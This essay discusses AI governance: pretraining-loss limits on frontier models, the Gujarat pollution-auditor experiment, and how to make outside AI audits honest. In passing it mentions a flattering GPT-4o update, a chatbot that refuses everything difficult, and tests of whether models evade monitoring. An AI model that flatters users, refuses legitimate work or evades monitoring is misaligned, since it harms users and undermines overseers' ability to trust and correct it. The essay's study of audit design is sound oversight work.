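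Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to the three words that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log *p* over those words, or (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) ÷ 3 = 0.92. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, about 2.5, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of training.

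Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

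| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

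Kaplan's next objection, an example of Goodhart's law, is that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be harder to keep safe. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity has risen about 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models. A cap that stopped pretraining from improving might therefore halve the speed of progress at best, though Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

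Developers could also make a model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some words in the sample. An auditor would notice this trick by reading the training code. It would be harder to tell whether a developer that adopts an unusual training method is gaming the limit or doing research.

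Companies also divide text into different units, called tokens (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.69. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this.

These objections are strong if perplexity is the only limit but much weaker if it is one of several, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed. Kaplan also wants several measures, verified by outside auditors, including direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Larsen and colleagues favour a perplexity limit despite its faults, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki's post doesn't name one. Pachocki and Kaplan both work for companies the limit would bind, which doesn't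 make either of them wrong but is a reason to let someone else choose the final metric.

### Paying pollution auditors differently in Gujarat

Since 1996, the more polluting factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms for false reports. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit that cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

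Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around two cities and randomly chose about half to follow new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that firm.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
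- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This table shows the share of airborne-particle readings that were just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

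| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as above the limit, while 59% were above it in the back-checks. Auditors seem to have recorded numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. Better pay and supervision therefore made existing auditors more honest, rather than just attracting honest ones.

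About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the factories' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the average reduction depends on a few very dirty factories under the old rules, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

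Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because the factories got all the changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised that part. More than a quarter of the factories submitted no audit in the first year, under either set of rules, so the regulator learned nothing about them from audits, however honest the auditors were.

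### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but the conflict of interest is the same in AI, since developers also choose and pay most of their auditors. There is no evidence that AI auditors invent results as some in Gujarat did. But the experiment shows that limiting how long an auditor may serve one client, and threatening to punish those who lie, are not always enough to keep reports honest.

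Back-checks would work well for some AI metrics. A second team could repeat 20% of the loan chatbot's price tests and compare the results. A conclusion that a frontier developer has "substantially complied" with its own safety plan would be much harder to back-check, because two honest auditors could disagree about it.

Random assignment needs enough auditors who can do the same work. In each year of the experiment, at least 34 firms were trained to measure the same pollutants. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, often at organisations that specialise in one risk. Random assignment could therefore send a biosecurity team to check a company's defences against hackers.

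The rules in Gujarat also fixed the scope by requiring every auditor to measure the same pollutants in the same parts of the factory, so a factory that wanted a good report needed false numbers. An AI developer can get a good report without falsifying anything by agreeing a narrow scope with its auditor. If one audit firm in five would accept such a scope, a developer that approaches five firms has a 67% chance of finding at least one. Central payment could help only if someone other than the developer also set the scope.

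Finally, factories cleaned up because the regulator used the audits. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten. The White House accord is voluntary, so no regulator can impose a comparable penalty on a company that breaks it.

### Power's thesis, and a reply

Michael Power, the accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits reshape organisations so that auditors can check them. Audits had spread through British hospitals, schools and universities, where outsiders can't easily judge the work itself. Auditors therefore checked the systems managers used to control the work, and organisations built systems for auditors to check. Power thought people could take comfort from this without learning much about the quality of the work.

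Power described two ways an audit can go wrong, and either could happen at the bank. The bank might hire a compliance team to keep its risk assessments tidy while the chatbot's developers carry on as before. Or the developers might reshape their work around the audit, running only the tests they can document and no longer having long, unplanned conversations with the chatbot. An organisation that did this would lose the kind of warning that came before the flattering GPT-4o update, when expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

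One argument for even a poor audit is that it makes a company write things down, and other people can then use the records. For example, researchers found faults in New York's hiring audits by recalculating the ratios that employers had posted. This is a good argument for requiring audits whose results become public, but a much weaker one for a report that only the company's board reads, because nobody outside can use the findings.

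### The independence gap in the White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its safety controls and then assess whether they work. US law has barred accountants from doing this for listed companies since 2002. California's register of AI auditors will bring conduct rules, but not until 2029.

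Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and some of Desai's proposed remedies, such as accreditation and minimum qualifications, would favour established firms like Schellman. But the gap is real, and anyone can confirm it by checking a two-page document for missing definitions.

Dependence on a developer can influence auditors more subtly than a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors need a developer's goodwill to see its next model, so they may soften a finding without being asked. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that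 auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. He also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so the closeness that could bias them may be hard to avoid. Regularly replacing some of the embedded auditors would be a compromise, though the new ones would need training.

Under Amodei's proposal, the auditors could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive material, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Some unfavourable findings also contain proprietary or security-sensitive material, so it matters a lot who decides what to redact.

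### Hidden tests, freer auditors and different paymasters

Auditors can hide the test questions to discourage a company from preparing only for the test. The bank can know that 95% of quotes must be correct without knowing which 500 questions the auditor will ask. Keeping the questions secret is harder with AI, because the auditor often has to send them to the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also add distinctive text to the questions that would later reveal whether a model had trained on them. Changing the questions for every audit helps too, as long as the new ones are equally difficult. Otherwise the bank's score could rise from 94% to 96% because the questions got easier.

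To catch a chatbot that refuses everything difficult, an auditor needs the freedom to add a metric, because hidden questions won't expose this behavior. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define the metrics and widen the scope when something worrying turns up. They also suggest that auditors record their questions, metrics and pass marks before seeing any results, so that they can't pick whichever metric suits the client. But if every auditor chose different metrics, nobody could compare two companies. A sensible split would be to fix a few metrics for everyone and reserve part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for tests the auditor chooses.

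Pooled payment addresses auditor leniency more directly. Regulators could run the pool, or the industry could fund it through a levy. Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares about losses that it covers, and a chatbot that puts off qualified borrowers may cost it nothing. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat experiment, which is some of the best evidence available, supports combining central payment with random assignment and back-checks. If developers in a pool could still choose their auditors, the auditors would still have a reason to please them.

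Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors. The body could set standards and withdraw an auditor's licence. It could also have a second team repeat some audits with the same access. Such a body can come under pressure too, as the PCAOB may have done when the SEC replaced most of its board, so the paper suggests giving several governments a say in appointments. The second team would need the same model, so the developer would have to keep a copy of every version an auditor had examined, along with its instructions and filters.
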